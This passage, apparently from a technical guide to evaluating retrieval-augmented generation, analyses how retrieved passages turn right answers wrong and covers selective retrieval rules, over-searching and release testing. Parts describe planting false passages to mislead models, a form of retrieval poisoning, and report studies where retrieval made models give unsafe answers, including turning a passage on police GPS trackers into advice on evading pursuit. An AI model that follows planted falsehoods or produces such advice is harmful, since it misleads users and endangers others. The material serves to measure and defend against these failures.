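Suppose a search returns a relevant false statement for 3 percent of the questions a model answers correctly without retrieval, and the model then gets 20 percent of those questions wrong. It loses 0.6 percent of its right answers to false statements. If near misses affect 40 percent of the questions and the model gets 10 percent of those wrong, it loses 4 percent of its right answers to near misses. In this invented example, near misses cause almost seven times as many losses as false statements, although each is half as likely to spoil an answer.

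In a real example from Yigit-Sert's results, GPT-4o lost 28 right answers when given three supposedly accurate passages, 31 when one of the three was false, 34 when two were, and 42 when all three were. Blaming the false passages for all 42 losses would make their effect look three times as large as it was, because GPT-4o lost only 14 more answers with them than with the accurate passages.

The Google searches by Wang and colleagues better show what happens without planted errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's own knowledge conflicted with the retrieved information on 19.2 percent of questions. Its own knowledge was right in 47.4 percent of those conflicts and the retrieved information in the other 52.6 percent. The figures suggest that these conflicts are the questions Claude got right only with retrieval or only without it. If so, the degradation rate was about 9.1 percent and the gain rate about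 10.1 percent, and retrieval would have changed many answers while raising average accuracy by only one percentage point.

Planted errors are still better for comparing models or prompts, because the experimenter can hold everything else fixed and knows what caused each change. They also show what could happen if someone tampered with a document collection. But only ordinary searches can show how many right answers a product is losing now.

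#### Repairs for false passages

Telling a model to abstain when its evidence is poor doesn't solve this problem, because a false passage can look like good evidence. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested three small models on the same questions with supportive, degraded, missing and misleading passages. The models abstained reliably when the evidence was missing, but when it was misleading they answered 41.6 percent of the questions under a prompt that explicitly allowed abstention. Of those answers, 63 percent repeated the planted error.

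A conflict check reduced the share of misleading questions answered to 13.3 percent, but it also discarded many correct answers. An NLI check kept more correct answers but failed when the model's knowledge and the false passage contained the same mistake.

Training can help a model keep giving correct answers when the retrieved documents are wrong. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) describes Knowledgeable-R1, a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. On questions that Qwen2.5-7B could answer without documents but was given wrong ones, the method raised accuracy from 32.5 to 89.6 percent on one dataset, from 19.8 to 79.6 percent on another, and from 28.5 to 66 percent on a third. Reinforcement learning with documents but without Knowledgeable-R1 reached 57.6, 46.5 and 62.5 percent, so the new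 method added only 3.5 points on the third dataset.

Reinforcement learning doesn't by itself protect a model's right answers. Zhou and colleagues tested four search agents trained this way, and these had the highest misleading rates in the study. With the permissive prompt on TriviaQA, they replaced an average of 37.6 percent of their right answers with the planted error, compared with 24.5 percent for small open models and 9.8 percent for commercial ones. The groups differ in many other ways, but rewarding a model for using search results may well lead it to rely on them too much.

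A team that finds a false passage in its own collection should correct or remove it. This takes little work and keeps the false passage from affecting the answer to any question that would have retrieved it.

### Long inputs and the position of a passage

The effect of input length is hard to isolate because adding passages also adds information. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Claude Opus four documents similar to each question, in addition to one altered to contain an error. With the extra documents, overall accuracy fell. The models adopted the planted error less often, but more often gave an answer that matched neither the altered document nor their own earlier answer. The longer input, the content of the four documents, or both may have caused these changes.

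The neutral-text condition separates the effect of length from the effect of content. For a more precise test, the evaluator can start with an oracle passage alone and then add neutral text until the input is as long as the real one. If the model answers correctly from the passage alone but fails as neutral text is added, length is the cause. If it fails only when real search results replace the neutral text, the cause is the content of those results.

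A passage's position can matter even in a short prompt. Zhou and colleagues tested two 8B models on prompts of at most 1,536 tokens, placing the edited passage first, second or fourth. Under the permissive prompt, the models replaced right answers with the planted error more often when the edited passage came last than when it came first, by 6.2 points for Llama and 8.1 for Qwen. Under the documents-first prompt, the differences were 3.8 points for Llama and 11.6 for Qwen. Only the 3.8-point difference could plausibly be zero.

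The position of the false answer within its passage also affected the misleading rate. On TriviaQA with the documents-first prompt, the rate averaged over fifteen systems was 37 percent when the false answer was near the end of the passage, 31.4 percent when it was near the beginning and 30.3 percent when it was in the middle. Not every model showed this order.

To check whether a lost answer is due to a position effect, the evaluator can move the oracle passage to the beginning, middle and end of the retrieved set. If the model answers correctly only when the passage is in some of these positions, a reranker may help by putting the best passage where the model uses it most reliably. The evaluator has to find that position by testing the model, since Cao and colleagues found that different models worked best with different orders. A reranker that mistakenly ranked a near miss first would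 give it the same advantage.

When right answers are lost because the retrieved text is too long, the simplest repair is to use fewer passages. This can also remove the only passage with the answer, so the evaluator should check how many of the answers gained through retrieval are lost.

### Comparing the model's own answer with the documents

Astute RAG, the method that Wang and colleagues developed, tries to protect right answers by having the model compare its own knowledge with the documents explicitly. It needs no training and works with models available only through a commercial interface. The method has three steps:

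1. The model writes down what it already knows about the question as one or more short passages. The prompt asks for accurate, relevant information and lets the model write nothing if it has nothing reliable to add.
2. The software combines these passages with the retrieved ones and labels each by its source. The model groups passages that agree, identifies conflicts between the groups and drops irrelevant text.
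3. The model proposes an answer from each group and chooses the most reliable. It considers where the information came from, how many passages support it, whether different sources confirm it and how thorough they are.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) outlines the method and adds the model's confidence to these criteria. The second step can run several times. By default it runs once, in the same prompt as the third, so the method makes two calls to the model instead of one.

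For the Olympics question, the model might first write that St. Louis hosted the 1904 Games alongside a world's fair. The search returns the passage about the committee choosing Chicago. Given both statements and their sources, the model might detect that they describe different events, the original choice in 1901 and the Games themselves. An ordinary RAG prompt doesn't instruct the model to look for such a difference.

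Wang and colleagues tested Astute RAG with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two Mistral models. In the worst case, where all the retrieved passages were unhelpful, it was the only retrieval method they tried that matched or exceeded the accuracy of the same models without retrieval. This compares average accuracy, so it doesn't show how many right answers Astute RAG lost.

The main risk is that the model anchors on its first answer. In the Google searches, the retrieved information was right in slightly more than half of the conflicts, so a system that always kept the model's own answer would avoid the losses but give up even more corrections. Cao and colleagues' prompt that showed a model its own earlier answer carried the same risk.

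Tran tested an extreme case of anchoring, a version of the filter that admitted a passage only if it contained the model's own answer. This version corrected just 2 to 12 percent of the model's errors. When the model is wrong, such a filter rejects passages that could correct the answer and admits those that repeat the mistake.

Astute RAG is less rigid, because it lets the model choose the retrieved answer. But it counts agreement between the model and the documents as a sign of reliability, and the two aren't always independent. A model may have learned a common misconception from the same kind of web page that the search now returns. Their agreement would then make the wrong answer look well supported. A fair test should include questions that the model gets wrong without documents, some with a correct passage in the search results and some with a passage that repeats the model's mistake.

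## Deciding whether to retrieve always, sometimes or never

A team that knows how many answers retrieval corrects and how many it makes wrong still has to decide when to use it. The team can retrieve for every question, for none, or selectively, with a rule or a model picking the questions for which documents are likely to help. The best choice depends on how much worse it is to make a right answer wrong than to leave a wrong one uncorrected.

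### Putting a price on a lost answer

In the 500-question example, the model answers 315 questions correctly closed-book, and retrieval gains 60 answers and loses 25. Suppose the team adds a rule that skips retrieval on some questions and keeps the closed-book answers there. The rule prevents 15 of the losses but gives up 20 of the gains. If a lost answer costs w times what a gained answer is worth, the three policies compare like this:

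| Policy | Gained | Lost | Accuracy | NDR | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always retrieve | 60 | 25 | 70% | 95% | 60 − 25w |
| Use the rule | 40 | 10 | 69% | 98% | 40 − 10w |
| Never retrieve | 0 | 0 | 63% | 100% | 0 |

Always retrieving is better than the rule when w is below 20/15, or 1.33, because its 20 extra gains then outweigh its 15 extra losses. The rule is better than never retrieving when w is below 4, because its 40 gains then outweigh its 10 losses. When w is between 1.33 and 4, the rule is the best policy, even though it gives slightly fewer right answers than always retrieving. When w is above 4, the team should leave retrieval off.

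The NDR alone isn't enough to decide when to retrieve. A system that never retrieves scores 100 percent, so a team that tried only to maximize the rate would turn retrieval off.

A team that cares only about the total number of right answers should set w to 1. One good reason to set it higher is that users have come to rely on the answers the model already gets right and have stopped checking them. The danger of wrong answers isn't enough to justify a higher value, because each gained answer removes a wrong answer just as each lost answer adds one.

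Abstentions can also change w. The scoring rule in *Why RAGs Hallucinate* gives a right answer 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −4. A right answer that becomes wrong therefore lowers the score by 5 points, while an abstention that becomes right raises it by only 1. So w is 5 if all the lost answers become wrong and all the gained answers replace abstentions. It is 0.2 if all the lost answers become abstentions and all the gained answers replace wrong ones. Real systems have a mixture, so the team should add up the points for every change, including abstentions that become wrong answers.

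The thresholds are imprecise. The 1.33 threshold comes from only 20 gains and 15 losses, and its 95 percent interval runs from about 0.7 to 2.6. A team whose w is 1.5 can't tell from this test whether the rule is worth having.

Retrieval also takes time and costs money. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, GPT-5.4 typically took 3.0 seconds to answer closed-book and cost $0.0006 per question. With the same model, OpenAI's RAG product took 9.2 seconds and cost $0.047. Subtracting a fixed cost for each search would favor the rule that retrieves only sometimes over always retrieving when their net values are otherwise close.

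### Skipping questions about popular subjects

*When Not to Trust Language Models* used an early form of selective retrieval based on the popularity of the question's subject, measured by monthly Wikipedia page views. Models tend to remember facts about famous people and places, so documents add less. For each type of question, such as who directed a film, the researchers chose the page-view threshold that gave the highest accuracy on a development set. The system retrieved documents only when the subject's popularity was below the threshold.

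They tested the idea on PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions they had built to include many obscure subjects. When GPT-3 always received the top passage from an embedding retriever, 17 percent of its answers changed from wrong to right and 10 percent changed from right to wrong. Another 24 percent were right with or without the passage, and 49 percent were wrong either way. The NDR was therefore 90 percent, but the model lost 10 of every 34 answers it had right closed-book. The top passage contained the correct answer for 88 percent of the questions the model gained and 14 percent of those it lost.

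A perfect rule would have scored 51 percent on these figures, compared with 41 percent for always retrieving. The best popularity rule reached 46.5 percent, 5.3 points above the best system without a rule. That gain is roughly half of the possible improvement, though the comparison isn't exact because the system that scored 46.5 percent also used background passages that GPT-3 had written itself. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters benefited much less, because they could answer so few questions without retrieval that the rule made them retrieve almost every time.

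Popularity is hard to use outside a test like this. The researchers generated the questions from database entries, so each one named a single subject with a known page-view count. If a customer asks why an invoice shows two charges, the question doesn't name a subject with a Wikipedia page, so there is no page-view count to use.

### Using the model's confidence

A more general approach is to retrieve when the model's closed-book answer seems uncertain. One sign of uncertainty is high entropy, meaning the model spread its probability over many possible next tokens instead of concentrating it on one. Another is disagreement among several of the model's answers to the same question.

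How unsure the model should be before it retrieves depends on the rates of gain and loss. Let c be the chance that the closed-book answer is right. Suppose retrieval corrects a share g of wrong answers and spoils a share l of right ones. Retrieval is worthwhile when the expected gain exceeds the weighted expected loss:

(1 − c) × g > w × c × l, or equivalently c < g / (g + w × l)

In the 500-question example, g is 60/185, or 32.4 percent, and l is 25/315, or 7.9 percent. When w is 1, the system should retrieve unless the model is at least 80 percent likely to be right. When w is 4, the threshold falls to 51 percent.

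The formula assumes that retrieval spoils high-confidence and low-confidence right answers equally often. But Wu and colleagues found that models were more likely to adopt a document's answer when they had given their own a low probability. Many of the right answers that retrieval spoils will therefore be low-confidence ones, and a confidence rule would retrieve for those anyway. The team also has to check on its own questions that answers with a measured confidence of 80 percent are right 80 percent of the time.

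Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, compared 35 methods of deciding when to retrieve, 27 of them based on measures of confidence. They used Llama 3.1 8B, a BM25 search of Wikipedia and 500 questions from each of six datasets:

| Dataset | Never retrieve | Always retrieve | Best confidence rule | Searches per question with that rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
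| Natural Questions | 44.6% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 0.81 |
| SQuAD | 17.6% | 31.2% | 31.8% | 0.96 |
| TriviaQA | 63.6% | 61.0% | 66.2% | 0.28 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 31.8% | 37.4% | 38.4% | 0.98 |
| HotpotQA | 28.6% | 41.0% | 41.4% | 0.99 |
| MuSiQue | 10.6% | 10.0% | 10.4% | 0.99 |

Choosing when to retrieve helped most clearly on TriviaQA, where the model could already answer most of the questions and always retrieving lowered its accuracy. The best rule there retrieved for only 28 percent of the questions and beat both always retrieving and never retrieving. On four of the other datasets, the best rule retrieved almost every time, so its results were close to those of always retrieving.

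Even the modest improvements are probably overstated. The fourth column shows the best of the 27 measures, selected on the same questions used to score it, and with that many measures, one will usually look good by luck. On Natural Questions, the best rule beats always retrieving by eight questions.

The more elaborate methods often needed much more computation. One version of Rowen, which checks whether answers agree across languages and across models, called a language model about 55 times per question on Natural Questions and scored 49.4 percent. The confidence measures needed no more than two calls. DRAGIN, which retrieves whenever the model's confidence drops partway through an answer, had the highest accuracy on TriviaQA, 66.6 percent, although its decisions were a poor guide to which questions the model could answer without help.

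### Training a classifier, or checking a draft

A developer can also train a separate model to decide when to retrieve. Adaptive-RAG, which Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested, uses a small classifier to predict whether a question needs no search, one search or several. It scored 45.4 percent on 2WikiMultiHopQA, 8 points above always retrieving once. However, a method that could search repeatedly on any question scored the same, so the advantage came from searching several times, not from skipping searches. On TriviaQA, where skipping matters most, the classifier scored 62.8 percent, slightly below never retrieving. A classifier trained to identify complicated questions may not identify the ones a model can answer without retrieval.

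*When Retrieval Helps* (Oh, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about mental health and can search 40 documents on coping, mental-health education and safety. The model first drafts a closed-book answer, then rates from 1 to 5 how much the user needs an explanation, how much they need advice on coping, and whether the draft is too general. High ratings trigger a search. A question that mentions a danger such as self-harm always triggers a search of the safety documents.

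Average quality was 4.15 closed-book, 4.12 when always retrieving and 4.17 with the selective rule. On questions designed to provoke unsafe or inappropriate replies, always retrieving caused more failures, including more unfounded assumptions about the user. The selective system failed no more often than the closed-book one.

The quality differences are very small. The selective system retrieved for only 9 percent of the ordinary questions and 7.5 percent of the difficult ones, so it was bound to behave much like the closed-book system. At the chosen settings, the safety trigger caused most of the searches, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the ratings pick the right questions.

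All these rules apply before the search, so they can't account for poor results. Kim and colleagues' repaired medical system instead screened the retrieved passages before deciding whether to use them. This doesn't reduce the number of searches, but it bases the decision on better information.

### How rewording a question changes the decision

A good rule should make the same decision however a question is worded. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six question-answering datasets. A language model and an error-generating program reworded each question in six ways, including casual phrasing, commands and spelling mistakes. Twelve people also wrote two new versions of each of 600 questions. The researchers tested DRAGIN and Search-o1, a method in which the model decides while reasoning whether to search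 and what to search for.

With a 32-billion-parameter model, the human rewording changed the decision about whether to retrieve in up to 55 percent of cases. A question counted even if only one of its two new versions changed the decision. Repeating the original questions word for word would show how many of the changes were random.

Spelling errors in the questions also lowered the larger model's accuracy with Search-o1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, from 63.4 to 50.6 percent. The errors were severe ("Who is the child of the director" became "Who is ght childer ar the directer"), so a few ordinary typos might do less damage. But the human versions lowered accuracy too, sometimes by about as much.

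Bad decisions about when to search explain only part of the drop. The model skipped a search it needed on at most 9.4 percent of the misspelled questions. Its searches also got worse. In one example, a person reworded a question about which of two film directors was born first. The model's first two searches were almost the same as for the original question, but by the fourth it was looking for the Korean director of *Harvest: 3,000 Years*, an Ethiopian film.

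Jang and colleagues didn't test separate classifiers or popularity rules. A popularity rule might be less sensitive to changes in wording, because the page-view count stays the same as long as the system recognizes the subject. Testing any rule on neatly edited questions will make its decisions look more reliable than they are. The team should use questions as customers typed them and include several wordings of the important ones.

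### Private and recent documents

The NDR is least informative for questions about a firm's internal files or last week's news, where companies most need retrieval. A model can't have learned this material in training, so it has almost no right answers that retrieval could turn into wrong ones. Even a search system that returned only irrelevant documents would have a nearly perfect NDR on these questions.

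*Why RAGs Hallucinate* shows how much retrieval can help when a model knows little of the material. The researchers asked 1,000 short factual questions three times each. Closed-book, GPT-5.4 answered 28.6 percent correctly, declined 16 percent and got about 56 percent wrong. Three commercial RAG systems gave wrong answers to only 2 to 3 percent. Only OpenAI's system used the same model as the closed-book test. It answered 94.8 percent correctly, so retrieval lost the correct answer on at most 5.2 percent of the questions and gained it on at least 66 percent.

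The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells one of the three systems. They disclose this and have published their logs. Their own product had the lowest accuracy of the three, and the two rival systems also made few errors, so favoritism among the products is unlikely to explain the main result. But a company that sells retrieval also benefits when retrieval in general looks good, and the test made searching easy. The team collected one web document for each question, and 982 of the 1,000 documents contained the answer. A real company's files may be harder to search because they can include several outdated versions of the same policy.

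The questions were also about public facts, so the study didn't test private documents directly. Its most useful evidence about private documents comes from the 18 questions whose answers were missing from the collection. Over three rounds, Google's system answered these questions 53 times out of 54, OpenAI's 12 times and CustomGPT.ai's 9 times. Google's system was right in 33 of its 53 answers because its model already knew the facts. The model wouldn't already know the facts in private files, so it would probably invent most of its answers when the files didn't contain them.

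For private and recent material, a team should therefore focus more on the gain rate and on how often the system answers when its documents don't contain the answer. The team needs to count those answers separately, because right-or-wrong scoring marks both abstentions and invented answers as wrong.

Retrieving a document can help a model even if the document was in its training data. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, trained their own models of up to 3 billion parameters, so they knew exactly what was in each one's training data. For the larger models, retrieving text from the training data gave 72 to 92 percent of the benefit of retrieving new text. They measured the benefit by the probability the model assigned to the correct answer, so the percentages could be different if measured by how many more questions the model answered correctly.

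### Facts and arithmetic

Documents help most when a question depends on a recorded fact. Singh and colleagues found modest gains on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, and almost no change on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Asked when the first Australian prime minister was elected, one model answered 1977 without documents and 1901 with them. When the documents included a history of the Apollo program, another answer changed from "200 years ago" to 1972, the year of the last Moon landing.

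A mathematics problem usually includes all the facts needed to solve it, and the difficulty is in working out the steps. For these problems, the search mostly returned worksheets, forum posts and product listings. It occasionally found a useful fact, such as the number of pints in a gallon.

This is weak evidence about current products. The models were very small by today's standards and had probably learned to solve few of the problems, so they had few right answers to lose. The factual gains are also uncertain, because the share of SimpleQA answers that exactly matched the reference hardly varied across models and settings. Much of the benefit may have been a higher probability for the right answer rather than more right answers. A team whose users ask for calculations should measure losses on those questions with its own model. If retrieval barely improves those answers, even a low loss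 rate is a reason to skip it.

### Models that decide when to search

Many products now let the model decide whether to search, and it can search several times before it answers. Cao and colleagues found that models used an optional search tool at very different rates. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a question has no answer to find.

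Nine models were given 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable questions were about the future, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Others contained a false assumption ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or left out something essential, such as whether "the capital of Georgia" refers to the country or the US state. The right response to an unanswerable question was to decline, express doubt or ask for clarification. The models could search up to ten times.

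With search, average accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5 to 68.8 percent, but the share of unanswerable questions handled correctly fell to 47.7 percent. The paper gives that share without search as 54.7 percent, although the scores it lists for the nine models average 53.6 percent.

One small model, Hermes 3 3B, accounts for most of the fall. Its score on the unanswerable questions dropped from 60.8 to 27.5 percent. The other eight models' scores fell by an average of only 2.5 points, and Kimi-K2's rose slightly. Search made nearly all the models answer a little too often, but the nine-model average overstates the problem for the larger ones.

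Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often users ask questions that have no answer. If every error is equally bad, then on the nine-model averages, search improves overall results unless more than about 69 percent of questions are unanswerable. If a wrong answer to an unanswerable question is four times as bad as a missed right answer, the limit falls to about 36 percent. A test set that contains only answerable questions won't show the losses on unanswerable ones.

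The documents are part of the cause. People seldom publish pages saying that something is unknown. In the study, only 13 to 22 percent of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions indicated that there was no answer. Six of the models responded correctly at least 89 percent of the time when all the documents indicated this. When all the documents appeared to support an answer, the models responded correctly no more than 20 percent of the time. Questions that retrieve many documents indicating there is no answer may also be easier to recognize as unanswerable, so the documents may not explain the whole difference.

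Xie and colleagues told the six models that declining was acceptable when a question had no answer. The models' average on unanswerable questions rose from 50.2 to 60.2 percent, while their accuracy on answerable ones fell from 71.4 to 69.9 percent. Showing the models examples of good refusals raised the average on unanswerable questions to 63.4 percent and lowered accuracy on answerable ones to 69.6 percent. Adding documents to the collection that explained why the questions had no answer worked less well, probably because the search seldom ranked them highly.

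A model that controls its own searches can also fail to stop. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, gave the open model Nemotron a passage that settled the question and let it search further. In 19 of 51 runs, it used up its search allowance and returned no answer. Nemotron had previously answered all these questions wrongly, so the empty replies were missed gains rather than losses. On easier questions, the same failure could replace right answers with empty replies, and an evaluator who drops empty replies from the results would miss those losses.

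### When retrieval makes answers less safe

Retrieval can also affect whether a model refuses a dangerous request. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025), a study from Bloomberg, tested eleven models on 5,592 harmful questions, with and without five passages from Wikipedia. Eight models gave unsafe answers markedly more often with the passages. For Llama 3 8B, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3 to 9.2 percent. If a safe answer scores 1 and an unsafe one 0, that model's NDR on these questions is about 91 percent.

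Dangerous documents caused only some of the unsafe answers. Of the retrieved document sets, 94.7 percent contained no harmful answer, and Llama 3 8B gave most of its unsafe answers when given safe documents. In one case, a model turned a passage about police using GPS trackers into advice on escaping pursuit. Models also added dangerous details of their own, even when the prompt told them to use only the documents. Safety training may carry over poorly to a prompt that asks for a summary of sources, though retrieval barely affected Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

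The prompts with and without documents had different instructions, so the passages may not explain the whole change. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, separated some of the possible causes by giving five open models different kinds of documents. All five were least safe when a document contained the harmful answer and safest when the documents were random. When the documents were on topic but lacked the answer, Qwen 2.5 7B was less safe than it was closed-book, Phi-4 was slightly less safe, and the other three were about as safe or safer. The effect varies so much that a team should test harmful requests on its own system, since a test set of ordinary factual questions won't reveal the problem.

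### A procedure for releasing a retrieval system

The first step is to divide the test questions by type and calculate the rates for each. In this invented example, a company's assistant answers questions about internal files and general knowledge:

| Question type | Questions | Right closed-book | Gained | Lost | NDR | Conditional loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal files | 400 | 8 | 310 | 1 | 99.8% | 12.5% |
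| General knowledge | 100 | 80 | 5 | 14 | 86.0% | 17.5% |
| All | 500 | 88 | 315 | 15 | 97.0% | 17.0% |

Retrieval lowers accuracy on general knowledge questions from 80 to 71 percent, even though the overall NDR is 97 percent. The company could retrieve documents only for questions about its files and answer the rest without them. It would then need to test how often the system misclassifies questions, because an internal question answered without documents will nearly always get a wrong answer or none.

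The team should set a limit on losses before it sees any results. The limit should be based on w, the number of gains needed to offset one loss. If w is 3, for example, a system with 60 gains should have at most 20 losses. The team should also set a minimum gain rate, because a system that never retrieves has no losses and would meet any limit.

Comparing the limit with the upper end of the confidence interval reduces the risk of approving a policy because of a lucky test. Suppose the limit is 5 percent of all questions in the original 500-question example. Always retrieving lost 5 percent, but its interval extends to 7.3 percent, so it fails. The selective rule lost 2 percent, and its interval extends to 3.6 percent, so it passes. Small groups are hard to approve this way, since even a question type with no losses needs about 75 questions to pass a 5 percent limit.

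If the team has tuned a selective rule, it should run this test on questions it didn't use for tuning. Otherwise the rule's result will be partly luck, like that of the best of 27 confidence measures.

Someone who knows the subject should then read every lost answer. Some will be marking errors, and repeated runs will show that others were due to chance. The reviewer should sort the rest by cause and seriousness. The rate counts all losses equally, but one wrong drug dose may justify delaying a release that is well within its limit, while ten wrong premiere dates for old films may not.

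The team should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the document collection or the prompt. A better model may answer so many questions correctly without retrieval that adding documents lowers its accuracy. New documents can introduce near misses for questions that retrieval didn't harm before, and a stricter prompt can turn right answers into refusals. The team should keep the old lost questions in the test but add new ones, since fixes aimed at the old questions may not help with others.

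Documents and questions also change gradually after release. To catch this, the team can generate a closed-book answer for a small random share of real questions without showing it to the user. At the prices in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, that answer costs little more than 1 percent as much as the answer with retrieval. Most real questions have no reference answer, so a reviewer has to read a sample of the cases where the two answers disagree and decide which is right.
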